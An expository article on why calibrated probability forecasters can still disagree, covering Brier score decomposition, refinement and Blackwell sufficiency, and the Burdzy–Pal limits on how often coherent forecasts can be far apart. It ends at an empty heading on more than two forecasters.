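# Disagreement among calibrated forecasters

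## What calibration means and why agreement seems to follow

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or method assigns to an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver today. A single forecast is hard to judge, because a 30% chance allows for both rain and dry weather, so people usually check many forecasts in groups. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and the same match holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

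Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, and that people often treat calibration as a minimum requirement for forecasters. The question is whether two forecasters who both meet this requirement must give the same probabilities.

### The argument for agreement

One can argue that calibrated forecasters must agree. Tomorrow has some chance of rain, say 60%, and a reliable forecaster works out that chance and states it. Two reliable forecasters therefore state the same number, so if one gives 60% and the other 30%, at least one is unreliable.

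The weak step is the one from "calibrated" to "states the chance". Calibration is a property of groups of days, and two forecasters need not group the days in the same way. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of recent work, describes one calibrated predictor that puts rain at 60% and another that puts it at 30%. Gopalan and Hu see no contradiction, because the two averages run over different sets of days. Tomorrow belongs to a different set for each forecaster, and rain can be twice as common in one set as in the other.

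Some writers also doubt that an event has a single true probability. Dawid held that we need not concern ourselves with the "true" probability of rain on a given day. One proposal was to define it as the frequency of rain on all days that are identical in every relevant respect, but he doubted that different forecasters would agree on which days those were. Höltgen (2026) goes further in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, arguing that every probability depends on a prediction method, which consists of a choice of which features of the situation to keep and a rule that turns those features into a number. On this view, even the equal odds on a roulette wheel come from a decision to ignore how the wheel is moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that used this motion to predict the outcome better than equal odds do.

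The case against the short argument holds even without this doubt. Gopalan and Hu include an ideal predictor that gives the true frequency of the event for each full description of a situation. Even then, a predictor that always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated. A reader who firmly believes in a true chance of rain can accept everything that follows.

### The terms, with a barometer

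Suppose a town has a record of 20 days, 8 of them wet. The *base rate* is the fraction of recorded days that were wet, here 40%.

A forecaster in the town owns a barometer. Pressure was low on 10 of the days, and 7 of those were wet. It was high on the other 10, and 1 of those was wet. The forecaster gives 70% whenever pressure is low and 10% whenever it is high, and so is calibrated. The forecaster's *information* is what the forecaster can tell apart, in this case low-pressure days and high-pressure days. Two low-pressure days get the same forecast even if one turns out wet and the other dry, because the forecaster can't tell them apart. A neighbour with no instrument, who knows only the base rate and gives 40% every day, is calibrated too.

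Before the forecaster looks at the barometer, the forecaster and the neighbour might both put the chance of rain at 40%. The probabilities that all the forecasters share before any of them receives private evidence are called a *common prior*. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), a paper about what people with different evidence can believe, defines it as a single probability distribution from which everyone's later probabilities follow by conditioning, which means keeping only the cases that a person's evidence leaves open. If the neighbour had grown up somewhere much wetter and started from 80%, the two would have no common prior, and they could disagree even after reading the same barometer.

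Calibration itself has a compact form. Let A be the event that it rains and X the forecaster's number, which changes from day to day. P(A | X) is the probability of A given the value of X. The forecaster is calibrated when

X = P(A | X).

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability x the forecaster gives, it rains on a fraction x of the days with that forecast. In *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, Burdzy and Pitman (2019) assume this condition for each of two experts who judge the same event. They point out that it is equivalent to saying that each expert's opinion is the probability of the event given some source of information.

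### The Brier score and its two parts

The neighbour who gives 40% every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The *Brier score* measures both calibration and how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one.

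The score splits exactly into two parts. Take the days on which a forecaster gave the number x, and let m be the fraction of them that were wet. The average squared error on those days is m(1 − m), which is the spread of the outcomes around their own average, plus (m − x)², which is the squared distance between the forecast and the frequency. There is no third term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Averaging over the groups, each in proportion to its number of days, gives

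Brier score = refinement part + calibration part.

The calibration part is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group, so a low value means the forecaster has sorted the days well. The table applies this to the town's 20 days and adds a forecaster who reads the barometer correctly but gives too high a probability at low pressure.

| Forecaster | Forecast at low pressure | Forecast at high pressure | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
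|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instrument | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Barometer | 70% | 10% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Barometer, overstated | 90% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The overstated forecasts do better than the neighbour's calibrated ones, which is why Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. They describe a forecast as a bin with a label on it. Changing the label changes only the calibration part of the score, while expertise lies in how cases are sorted into bins. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved a version of this two-part split for every proper scoring rule, not only for squared error. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who want the best expected score can do no better than state their real probabilities.

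In practice, forecasts can do badly on one part and well on the other. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders commonly read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured the calibration of such prices by subject on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. Political contracts were by far the worst calibrated, with a calibration part of 0.024 compared with almost zero for sports. Yet their Brier score was much better, at 0.119 compared with 0.185 for sports. The questions were different, so this does not prove that political traders are more skilled than sports traders, but it does show that forecasts with a poor calibration figure can have a good overall score.

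### A track record is a probability space

It is unclear from the equation X = P(A | X) whose probability P is. For a finished list of forecasts, we can define P without referring to anyone's beliefs.

Suppose two forecasters have both answered N questions whose outcomes are all known. The list of questions, with each forecaster's probability and the outcome, is a *track record*. If we pick one question at random, giving each a weight of 1/N, the questions form a probability space, which is a set of cases with weights that add up to 1. Let A be the event that the picked question turned out yes, and let X and Y be the first and second forecasters' probabilities for it. Then P(A) is the base rate, the number of yes outcomes divided by N, and P(A | X = 0.7) is the fraction of yes outcomes among the questions that the first forecaster put at 70%. If that forecaster is exactly calibrated on the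 list, this fraction is 0.7, and every other probability the forecaster used also matches its fraction of yes outcomes, so X = P(A | X). Likewise, Y = P(A | Y) if the second forecaster is exactly calibrated.

Both equations follow from counting alone, so they hold however the forecasters arrived at their forecasts, even if they guessed. The forecasters need no prior, let alone a common one. Whoever draws the question afterwards sets the weights.

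DeGroot and Fienberg give three ways to read the frequencies in a forecaster's record: as counts over the days so far, as limits over an endless run of days, or as the personal probabilities of an observer who is comparing the forecasters. They adopt the observer's reading. DeGroot (1987) builds on it in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, where he defines a calibrated expert as someone whose probability you would take over as your own. Foster and Hart use counts, giving each of the t days so far probability 1/t.

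The counting version is useful because much mathematics already exists for people who start from the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. Burdzy and Pitman's two experts, for example, agree on an initial P. On a track record, equal weights on the questions can serve as that P. Any theorem that uses only the two calibration equations therefore applies to any two forecasters who are calibrated on the same list, even if they would have disagreed about everything at the outset. Conversely, a list of questions can exactly reproduce any example with finitely many cases and rational probabilities. Theorems about what the forecasters know of each other's knowledge need further assumptions that counting does not supply.

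One consequence is immediate. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gave the number x to n questions. Then exactly x times n of them turned out yes. Adding this up over all the numbers the forecaster used gives the total of the forecasts on one side and the total of yes outcomes on the other. Dividing by N,

average of X = P(A) = average of Y.

*Two forecasters who are calibrated on the same list have the same average forecast, because each average equals the base rate.* In the town, 8 of the 20 days were wet. The barometer owner's forecasts add up to 10 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.1 = 8 and the neighbour's to 20 × 0.4 = 8, so both average 0.4.

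*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which both forecasters vary their forecasts. One forecasts 1/3 for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the last third. The other forecasts 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. They differ by 33 percentage points on two days out of three, yet both average 4/9.

Two forecasters calibrated on the same list have the same average forecast, so one's forecasts cannot be sometimes higher and never lower than the other's. For example, if one weather service always gives ten points more than another, at most one of them is calibrated.

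A weaker condition than calibration is enough for forecasters' averages to agree. Höltgen counts predictions as calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur in it, and the averages agree if this holds for the whole list. He notes that such a property lets you know how many of the events will happen, but not which ones.

### Real records

No real forecaster matches the frequencies exactly. Sometimes an exact match is arithmetically impossible, since a forecaster who gives 50% on seven days cannot see rain on three and a half of them. Mismatches also arise by chance. If each of 100 days has an independent 70% chance of rain, it will often rain on 65 or 75 of them.

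A weaker form of the result about averages holds when calibration is only approximate. Guo and colleagues call an expert approximately calibrated when, at every number the expert uses, the frequency is within some margin ε of the forecast. Each expert's average is then within ε of the base rate, so two experts' averages are within 2ε of each other. A similar bound applies to the *expected calibration error*, a common summary of a whole record that measures the average distance between forecast and frequency. Two forecasters' averages can differ by no more than the sum of their errors. Le found an error of 0.008 for sports contracts on Kalshi and 0.117 for political ones. On the same list of questions, two forecasters with the sports error would have averages within 1.6 percentage points of each other, while two with the political error could have averages up to 23 points apart.

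The largest recent measurement of forecast calibration is probably *The knowability of the future*, a preprint that covers about a million resolved prediction-market contracts on four platforms, in twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. It found that prices were highly calibrated, even early on when information was scarce, but had systematic biases. Le's data, which cover 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and its blockchain-based rival Polymarket, illustrate how large a bias can be in one subject area. Political contracts on Kalshi priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, and weather contracts at the same price about 69%. Political contracts were only 3% of the Kalshi markets, so prices can easily be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for politics.

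It is just as important that the forecasters answer the same questions. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters who answer different questions can have quite different average forecasts, because the base rates differ. On Kalshi, 24.0% of weather markets resolved yes, compared with 41.3% of sports markets. Base rates can differ even when the subject is the same. In politics, 40.2% of markets resolved yes on Kalshi and 30.7% on Polymarket.

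### Four questions in place of one

Calibrated forecasters can share an average and still disagree widely, and whether they "must agree" depends on what agreement means. It could concern a single event, such as rain tomorrow, where the question is how far apart two calibrated forecasts can be. It could mean being close on most of a list of events, even if they are far apart on a few, though some calibrated pairs differ every day. It could mean agreeing only after they have told each other their forecasts and had the chance to revise them. Or it could mean agreeing in the long run, after both have watched the same very long sequence of outcomes. In the long run, the calibration test itself becomes an issue, because Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass it.

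## Two rain forecasters who are both calibrated and never agree

Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered days. One forecaster has noticed the pattern and gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Foster and Hart use this example, which they describe as well known, to argue for the Brier score.

Both forecasters are calibrated. One forecasts either 100% or 0%, and it rains on all of the 100% days and none of the 0% days. The other always forecasts 50%, and it rains on half of all days. Calibration requires their average forecasts to be equal, and both average 50%. But their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points every day, and observing more days doesn't narrow the gap.

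The constant forecaster's probability exactly matches the frequency of rain only after an even number of days. After 11 days, 6 have been wet, a frequency of about 55%, and the calibration part of the Brier score is 0.002. After any odd number of days t, this part is 1/(4t²), which soon becomes negligible.

Calibration alone therefore does not guarantee that two forecasters will agree on even one day in a thousand. Their Brier scores differ, however. The forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0, and the constant forecaster scores 0.25, because a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it rains. Since both are calibrated, the whole difference comes from the refinement term of the score.

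The disagreement depends on the weather having a pattern that someone can find. Among days on which a calibrated forecaster says x, the average squared error is x(1 − x). Averaging over all days, and writing μ for the base rate and X for the forecast, gives

Brier score = μ(1 − μ) − variance of X.

A calibrated forecaster has a better Brier score than someone who always forecasts the base rate, and the difference is exactly the variance of the calibrated forecasts. Foster and Hart point out that if each day's weather were an independent toss of a fair coin, the refinement part of the score would stay close to 0.25 for any forecaster in the long run. Calibrated forecasts could then hardly vary, so two calibrated forecasters would both forecast about 50% every day.

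### When one forecaster knows everything the other knows

*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) argues that refinement can differ only between forecasters who use different evidence, for example air pressure and water temperature. This is right if evidence that a forecaster has but ignores doesn't count as used. The constant forecaster may have a calendar and a full record of past rain but ignore both. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) notes that forecasters may not use all the information they have. A calibration test can't detect this, because it groups days only by the stated probability.

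In the alternating weather, the forecaster who knows the pattern could work out the other's forecast at any time. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) likewise defines a better-informed expert as one who receives the other expert's signal and a further private one. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that ideal forecasts based on all of another forecaster's information and more always score better, unless the extra information doesn't change the forecasts.

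For the Brier score we can say by how much. Let A be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, let X be the better-informed forecaster's number and Y the other's. Then

A − Y = (A − X) + (X − Y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the days produces the two squared terms and a cross term, 2(A − X)(X − Y). The better-informed forecaster knows both X and Y. Among days that look the same to that forecaster, X − Y is fixed and A − X averages zero, so the cross term vanishes. This leaves

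Brier score of Y − Brier score of X = average of (X − Y)².

In the alternating weather, both sides equal 0.25. In the town with the barometer, the two scores differ by 0.09, which is the square of the 30-point gap between the barometer owner's forecast and the neighbour's.

If one calibrated forecaster knows everything the other knows and makes full use of it, equal Brier scores mean identical forecasts. So two equally accurate forecasters who make full use of their information can disagree only if each has information the other lacks.

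### Refinement as an ordering

The Brier score is one way to compare calibrated forecasters, and its choice of squared error is somewhat arbitrary. DeGroot and Fienberg wanted a comparison that did not depend on such a choice. In their definition, forecaster A is *at least as refined* as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding random noise. More exactly, let a(x) be the fraction of days on which A says x, and b(y) the fraction on which B says y. There must be probabilities h(y | x), for replacing A's number x with the number y, such that for every y

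Σ h(y | x) a(x) = b(y) and Σ h(y | x) x a(x) = y b(y),

with both sums over x. The first condition ensures that the imitated numbers come up as often as B's. The second ensures that they are calibrated.

Suppose the weather alternates between wet and dry for 80 days, and a third calibrated forecaster says 75% on half the days and 25% on the other half. We can imitate this forecaster by listening to the one who knows the pattern. On the 40 wet days we hear 100%, and we say 75% on 30 of them and 25% on 10. On the 40 dry days we hear 0%, and we say 75% on 10 of them and 25% on 30. We therefore say 75% on 40 days, 30 of which are wet, as calibration requires. The imitation has a Brier score of 0.1875, between the scores of the first two forecasters.

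DeGroot cautions that this does not reproduce B's actual forecast on a given day. It produces forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's.

The idea comes from *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), a paper about sources of information in general. An experiment here is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world, such as a forecaster's number when the state is rain or no rain. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any decision, every set of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. One experiment is sufficient for another if adding noise to the first can imitate the second.

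Anyone who can imitate B's forecasts by adding noise to A's can follow any plan designed for a listener to B, so hearing A is never worse than hearing B. Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two possible states, such as rain and no rain. If no decision-maker would do better by listening to B, then B's forecasts can be imitated by adding noise to A's. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture on the general version, explains that noise can only pull beliefs back towards the starting probability. A more refined forecaster's numbers are therefore more spread out around the same average.

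A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is at the top of the ordering, and one who always states the base rate is at the bottom. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) measures the distance between two forecasters as the most a listener could gain from hearing one instead of the other, across all decisions where each action's payoff differs by at most one unit between the two kinds of weather. For the alternating weather, the distance between the forecaster who knows the pattern and the constant one is 0.5. Someone who bets 50 cents on the weather each day at even odds wins every time after hearing the first forecaster, but only breaks even after hearing the second.

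Between the top and the bottom, many pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely states, which we can think of as calm, cloudy and stormy days. It rains on 10% of calm days, 50% of cloudy days and 70% of stormy days. One forecaster can recognise only stormy days, and says 70% on those and 30% on all others. Another can recognise only calm days, and says 10% on those and 60% on all others. Both are calibrated, since 30% is the average of 10% and 50%, and 60% is the average of 50% and 70%. Yet they never agree, and their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points on calm days, 30 on cloudy days and 10 on stormy days.

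Which forecaster is more useful depends on the listener's costs. Suppose a month has 10 days of each kind, a soaking costs $20, and hiring an umbrella costs $4 a day, so hiring one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 20%. The storm-spotter never forecasts a chance below 20%, so a listener hires an umbrella every day and pays $120. A listener to the calm-spotter goes without on calm days, gets soaked once, and pays $100 in all. If an umbrella costs $13 a day, hiring one is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 65%. The calm-spotter never forecasts a chance that high, so a listener never hires an umbrella, gets soaked 13 times, and pays $260. A listener to the storm-spotter hires an umbrella on the 10 stormy days, gets soaked 6 times on the other days, and pays $250.

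The calm-spotter has the better Brier score, 0.19 against the storm-spotter's 0.21, but the storm-spotter is more useful to someone for whom an umbrella costs $13. Foster and Hart (2026) explain such reversals in *Proper Calibeating*. Every decision under uncertainty generates a proper scoring rule, and the forecaster who is more refined as measured by one rule can be less refined as measured by another. DeGroot and Fienberg show that when one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another, no proper scoring rule reverses their order. When neither is at least as refined as the other, which one is more accurate depends on the scoring rule.

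### Two switches

Calibrated forecasters can disagree even when neither is better than the other. In the alternating weather one forecaster is plainly better, but in the next example the two are equally good by any standard.

Two independent switches are each on with probability 1/2. Event A happens only if both are on. Ann sees only switch 1, and Ben sees only switch 2. Each gives A a 0% chance if the switch they see is off and a 50% chance if it is on, because the other switch is on half the time.

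| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Probability | Event A | Ann | Ben | Gap | Ann's squared error | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1/4 | happens | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 1/4 | does not happen | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 0.25 | 0 |
| off | on | 1/4 | does not happen | 0% | 50% | 50 points | 0 | 0.25 |
| off | off | 1/4 | does not happen | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

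Ann says 50% in the top two rows, and A happens in one of them. She says 0% in the bottom two, and A happens in neither. So she is calibrated, and Ben is too by the same argument. Each has an average squared error of 0.125. Yet their forecasts are 50 points apart half the time. In those cases the two forecasts average 25%, which is too high because A cannot happen.

Their equality goes beyond the Brier score. Ann and Ben each say 50% half the time and 0% half the time, so each is at least as refined as the other. Every proper scoring rule gives them the same expected score, and someone who could hear only one of them would have no reason to choose either, whatever the decision. *Equal calibration and equal accuracy together still do not force agreement.*

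Ann and Ben agree half the time, but two calibrated forecasters can also never agree. If we change the rates of rain in Tang and Zhang's example to 0% on calm days, 50% on cloudy days and 100% on stormy days, the calibrated storm-spotter says 25% on calm and cloudy days and 100% on stormy days. The calibrated calm-spotter says 0% on calm days and 75% on cloudy and stormy days. Both have a Brier score of 0.125, but they never give the same number. *Contradictory predictions* (2019) derives a limit on how often much larger gaps can occur between two experts with different information.

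### Does the better-informed forecaster have the real probability?

One could reply that these are not true disagreements, because there is a real probability of rain and the better-informed forecaster gives it. On an odd day in the alternating weather, rain is certain, and the forecaster who says 50% doesn't know it. On this view, the examples show that some calibrated forecasters are ignorant, not that two different probabilities can both be correct.

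For the alternating weather this is a fair description, and it gives a reason to prefer one number to the other.

It does not work for the switches, because neither Ann nor Ben is better informed. When switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, Ann says 50% and Ben says 0%. Both are right given what they see, since A happens in half of the cases in which switch 1 is on and in none of the cases in which switch 2 is off. Someone who could see both switches would say 0%, as Ben does. When switch 1 is off and switch 2 is on, that person would agree with Ann. When both are on, Ann and Ben both say 50%, but that person would say 100%.

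A forecaster who is better overall can still be further off on a particular occasion. Suppose now that switch 1 is on a quarter of the time and switch 2 three quarters of the time. Ann says 75% when switch 1 is on, Ben says 25% when switch 2 is on, and each says 0% otherwise. Ann is now strictly more refined. We could imitate Ben by saying 25% whenever Ann says 75% and on a random two thirds of the occasions when she says 0%. Her Brier score is 0.047 and his is 0.141, and any decision-maker who could hear only one of them should choose Ann. But one time in sixteen, switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, so A cannot happen. Ann then says 75%, while Ben, who knows that switch 2 is off, says 0%. DeGroot and Fienberg make the general point that a forecaster can be sufficient for another without being sufficient for the two together.

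The reply could be amended to say that the real probability is the one that follows from all the available information. On a cloudy day in Tang and Zhang's example, that would be 50%, while the storm-spotter says 30% and the calm-spotter says 60%. So there may be a real probability that neither calibrated forecaster gives. But it would depend on what information is available. If an instrument could tell some cloudy days from others, 50% would itself be an average over different kinds of cloudy day. With the switches, the available information determines the outcome, so the "real probability" is always 0% or 100%.

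The reply can be kept only as a claim about a fixed body of information. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses this claim using a test that is much harder to pass than ordinary calibration. The forecasts must use only the given information, and must match the frequency of rain on every set of days that someone could pick out with that information. The constant forecaster in the alternating weather would fail this test if the information included the calendar, because the odd days are all wet. Any two sets of forecasts that pass must be essentially identical in the long run, so there is a correct answer for that information. Ann's forecasts are the correct ones for someone who sees switch 1, and Ben's for someone who sees switch 2.

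## How far apart two calibrated forecasters can be, and how often

One weather service can give rain tomorrow a 100% chance while another gives it 10%, and both can be calibrated. But two calibrated forecasters cannot disagree this sharply very often, and mathematicians have worked out the exact limit.

In *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) asked how someone who hears several experts should combine their probabilities. To answer this, they needed to know which sets of forecasts the experts could give together. A *coherent pair* is two sets of forecasts that could both be calibrated for the same events. Not every pair is coherent. Dawid and his coauthors wrote that it would seem paradoxical if one expert's probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the other expert always gave 100% minus that number.

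In his 2009 book *The Search for Certainty*, the mathematician Krzysztof Burdzy showed that two coherent forecasts differ by 90 percentage points or more at most half the time. Jim Pitman lowered this limit to 20% with a proof of a few lines. In 2019 Burdzy and Soumik Pal found the exact limit, just over 18%, in *Contradictory predictions*.

Their theorem covers every gap above 50 points. Write the gap as 1 − d, so that d measures how far the two forecasts fall short of total contradiction. For any d between 0 and 1/2, and any coherent pair X and Y,

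P(|X − Y| ≥ 1 − d) ≤ 2d/(1 + d),

and for each d some pair reaches the limit. On a track record, the left side is the fraction of questions on which the two forecasters are at least that far apart.

| Gap of at least | d | Exact limit, 2d/(1 + d) | Pitman's limit, 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 0.4 | 57% | 80% |
| 80 points | 0.2 | 33% | 40% |
| 90 points | 0.1 | 18% | 20% |
| 99 points | 0.01 | 2% | 2% |

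Two calibrated forecasters can never be 100 points apart, because if one says 0% and the other says 100%, the event would have to both happen and not happen. Gaps close to 100 points must be rare, but calibrated forecasters can be 60 points apart on more than half of all questions.

### A record that reaches the limit

A factory sells 1,100 machines, of which 100 have a motor fault and another 100 have a wiring fault. Every faulty machine breaks down within a year, and the other 900 keep running. Two inspectors, Cora and Dan, estimate the chance that each machine will break down. Cora can recognise only motor faults, and Dan can recognise only wiring faults.

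| Machines | Cora | Dan | Breaks down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 10% | no |
| 100 with a motor fault | 100% | 10% | yes |
| 100 with a wiring fault | 10% | 100% | yes |

Cora says 100% about 100 machines, and all of them break down. She says 10% about the other 1,000, and 100 of those break down, the ones with wiring faults. She is therefore calibrated, and Dan is too by the same count. They are 90 points apart on 200 of the 1,100 machines, which is 18.2%, exactly the limit for d = 0.1.

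Each inspector has a Brier score of 0.082, which is better than the 0.149 someone would get by giving every machine the base rate of 18.2%.

The same design reaches the limit for any other d below 1/2. The inspectors say d instead of 10%, and each fault affects a fraction d/(1 + d) of the machines. If we ask instead whether a machine will keep running, every forecast p becomes 1 − p and the gaps stay the same. Combining an original list with a reversed one also reaches the limit, and for gaps of 90 points the combined base rate can be anywhere between 18% and 82%. Burdzy and Pitman left open what the exact limit is for rarer or more common events.

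The design relies on each inspector knowing something that the other does not. Burdzy and Pitman show that if one forecaster knows everything the other knows and makes full use of it, gaps of 1 − d or more can occur on at most a fraction d of the questions. Gaps of 90 points or more can therefore occur on at most 10% of questions. This limit is reached when an event happens 10% of the time, one forecaster always says 10%, and the other always knows the outcome.

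Forecasters whose forecasts are statistically independent can come very close to the general limit. As before, Ann and Ben each see one of two independent switches and forecast whether both are on. If each switch is on 90% of the time, each of them says 90% when their switch is on and 0% when it is off. They are 90 points apart whenever exactly one switch is on, which happens 18% of the time. Independent forecasts can't be this far apart more often. Burdzy and Pitman conjectured the limit, which is 2d(1 − d) for a gap of d, and Stanisław Cichomski and Fedor Petrov proved it in 2022.

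### Pitman's proof

Pitman's limit of 2d can be proved by counting alone. Suppose d is less than 1/2, and Cora and Dan are calibrated on the same N questions. A forecast is low if it is at most d, and high if it is at least 1 − d.

1. If their forecasts are at least 1 − d apart, one is low and the other is high. The larger forecast is at most 1, so the smaller is at most d. The smaller is at least 0, so the larger is at least 1 − d.
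2. Take the questions on which Cora is low and Dan is high. The ones that turned out yes are all among Cora's low questions. She is calibrated, so at most a fraction d of her low questions turned out yes.
3. The ones that turned out no are all among Dan's high questions. He is calibrated, so at most a fraction d of his high questions turned out no.
4. Hence there are at most d × (Cora's low questions + Dan's high questions) on which Cora is low and Dan is high.
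5. By the same argument, there are at most d × (Dan's low questions + Cora's high questions) on which Dan is low and Cora is high.
6. Because d is less than 1/2, no forecast is both low and high. Cora's low and high questions therefore add up to at most N, and so do Dan's. Adding lines 4 and 5 gives at most d × 2N questions, a fraction 2d of the list.

For the factory, this allows up to 220 machines with a 90-point gap, but only 200 have one. Line 3 allows a tenth of Dan's high forecasts to fail, but none of his 100 forecasts of 100% failed, which accounts for 10 of the 20 extra machines. The other 10 come from Cora's side.

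To get the exact limit, we need to count more carefully. Take the questions on which Cora says x and those on which Dan says y, where x and y are at least 1 − d apart. These two groups can have different frequencies of yes only because of the questions that belong to one group and not the other. *Contradictory predictions* proves that the difference is at most the share of such questions in the two groups taken together. So the overlap is at most a fraction d of the combined group. The combined group is the sum of the two groups minus the overlap, which gives

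overlap ≤ d/(1 + d) × (size of Cora's group + size of Dan's group).

In the factory, Cora gives 10% to 1,000 machines and Dan gives 100% to 100 machines. The two groups overlap in 100 machines, and the formula also gives 1,100/11 = 100.

If each of Cora's extreme numbers is far from only one of Dan's, and each of Dan's from only one of Cora's, we can add this up over all such pairs without counting any group twice, and the total is at most 2d/(1 + d) of the list. But Cora's 5% might be matched with both a 96% and a 99% from Dan, in which case her group counts twice and the sum is too large. Burdzy and Pal deal with this by rearranging the record in many steps, which reduce the number of different forecasts while keeping large gaps essentially as common. Burdzy and Pitman called the proof long and difficult and hoped that someone would find a simpler one. *Contradictory predictions with multiple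 agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) gives an independent proof that also covers more than two forecasters.

### Why the limit jumps at 50 points

Two calibrated forecasters can be 51 points or more apart on at most 66% of days. As the gap shrinks towards 50 points, this limit rises towards two thirds. At exactly 50 points it jumps to 100%, because in the alternating weather example one forecaster always says 50% and the other always knows the outcome, so they are 50 points apart every day.

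The jump happens because 50% is the only forecast with possible forecasts 50 points away on both sides, at 0% and 100%. The constant forecaster can therefore be 50 points from the other on both dry days, when the other says 0%, and wet days, when the other says 100%. A larger gap is possible in only one direction, since a forecast below 50% can be more than 50 points away only from higher forecasts, and one above 50% only from lower ones. The constant forecaster could then be that far from the other on some days, but calibration would require them to be closer on other days. Line 6 of Pitman's proof fails at d = 1/2 because a forecast of 50% counts as both low and high.

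### The average gap

We can also limit the average gap over all questions. For two forecasters who are calibrated on a list with base rate p,

average of |X − Y| ≤ 2p(1 − p).

This is largest, at 50 points, when half of the events happen. It is 32 points for a base rate of 20% and 9.5 points for a base rate of 5%.

Burdzy and Pitman derive the limit from a 1980 result by Pitman and Lester Dubins that the larger of the two forecasts averages at most p(2 − p). The gap between two numbers is twice the larger minus their sum, and each forecaster averages p, so the average gap is at most 2p(2 − p) − 2p = 2p(1 − p). The average gap reaches this limit when one forecaster always says p and the other always knows the outcome. Their forecasts are 1 − p apart on the fraction p of questions that turn out yes and p apart on the rest, which averages to 2p(1 − p).

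For rare events, the average gap puts a tighter limit on how often two forecasters can contradict each other than the Burdzy–Pal theorem does. If 5% of the events happen, the average gap is at most 9.5 points, so gaps of 90 points can occur on at most 9.5/90, or 10.6%, of the questions, compared with the theorem's limit of 18%. For common events, the theorem is tighter. No pair of forecasters reaches the theorem's limits for all gap sizes at once, and adding those limits up shows only that the average gap is at most 69 points.

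According to *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, the pair with the largest average gap, a constant forecaster and an all-knowing one, also has the largest average squared gap, p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. Higher powers give more weight to large gaps, and the worst pair eventually changes. With a base rate of 50%, the average cubed gap for the constant and all-knowing forecasters is 0.125. Another calibrated pair reaches 0.148 over four questions. On two of them, both forecasters say 67% and the event happens. On the third, the first forecaster says 67% and the second says 0%, on the fourth they swap, and neither event happens. Kravchenko (2024), in *Coherent distributions*, found the largest possible average for every power when the base rate is 50%. The constant and all-knowing forecasters remain the worst pair up to a power of about 2.26.

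Researchers would like a general method for finding the worst pair for any measure of disagreement. If two forecasters are calibrated on each of two lists, they are calibrated on the joined list, and their average disagreement there lies between their averages on the separate lists. So we only need to search among *extreme* pairs, which are those we cannot build by joining two different coherent pairs. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* constructs an extreme pair with infinitely many combinations of forecasts. This disproves Burdzy and Pitman's conjecture that each forecaster in an extreme pair uses at most two numbers, as Cora and Dan do, which would have made the search easy. *On the Existence of Extreme Coherent Distributions with No Atoms* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2023) constructs an extreme pair in which no single combination has a positive probability.

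Cichomski and Osękowski (2023), in *Coherent Distributions on the Square*, characterised the extreme pairs by two conditions. The forecasts must leave only one possible frequency of yes for each combination of numbers, and no part of the record may be a coherent pair by itself unless it is a scaled-down copy of the whole. These conditions have not led to an easy way to check whether a given pair is extreme. Kravchenko showed that even simple quadratic measures of disagreement can have worst cases with arbitrarily many different forecasts. As of 2024, it was still open whether a pair in which no single combination is likely can be the only worst case for some measure.

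### More than two forecasters

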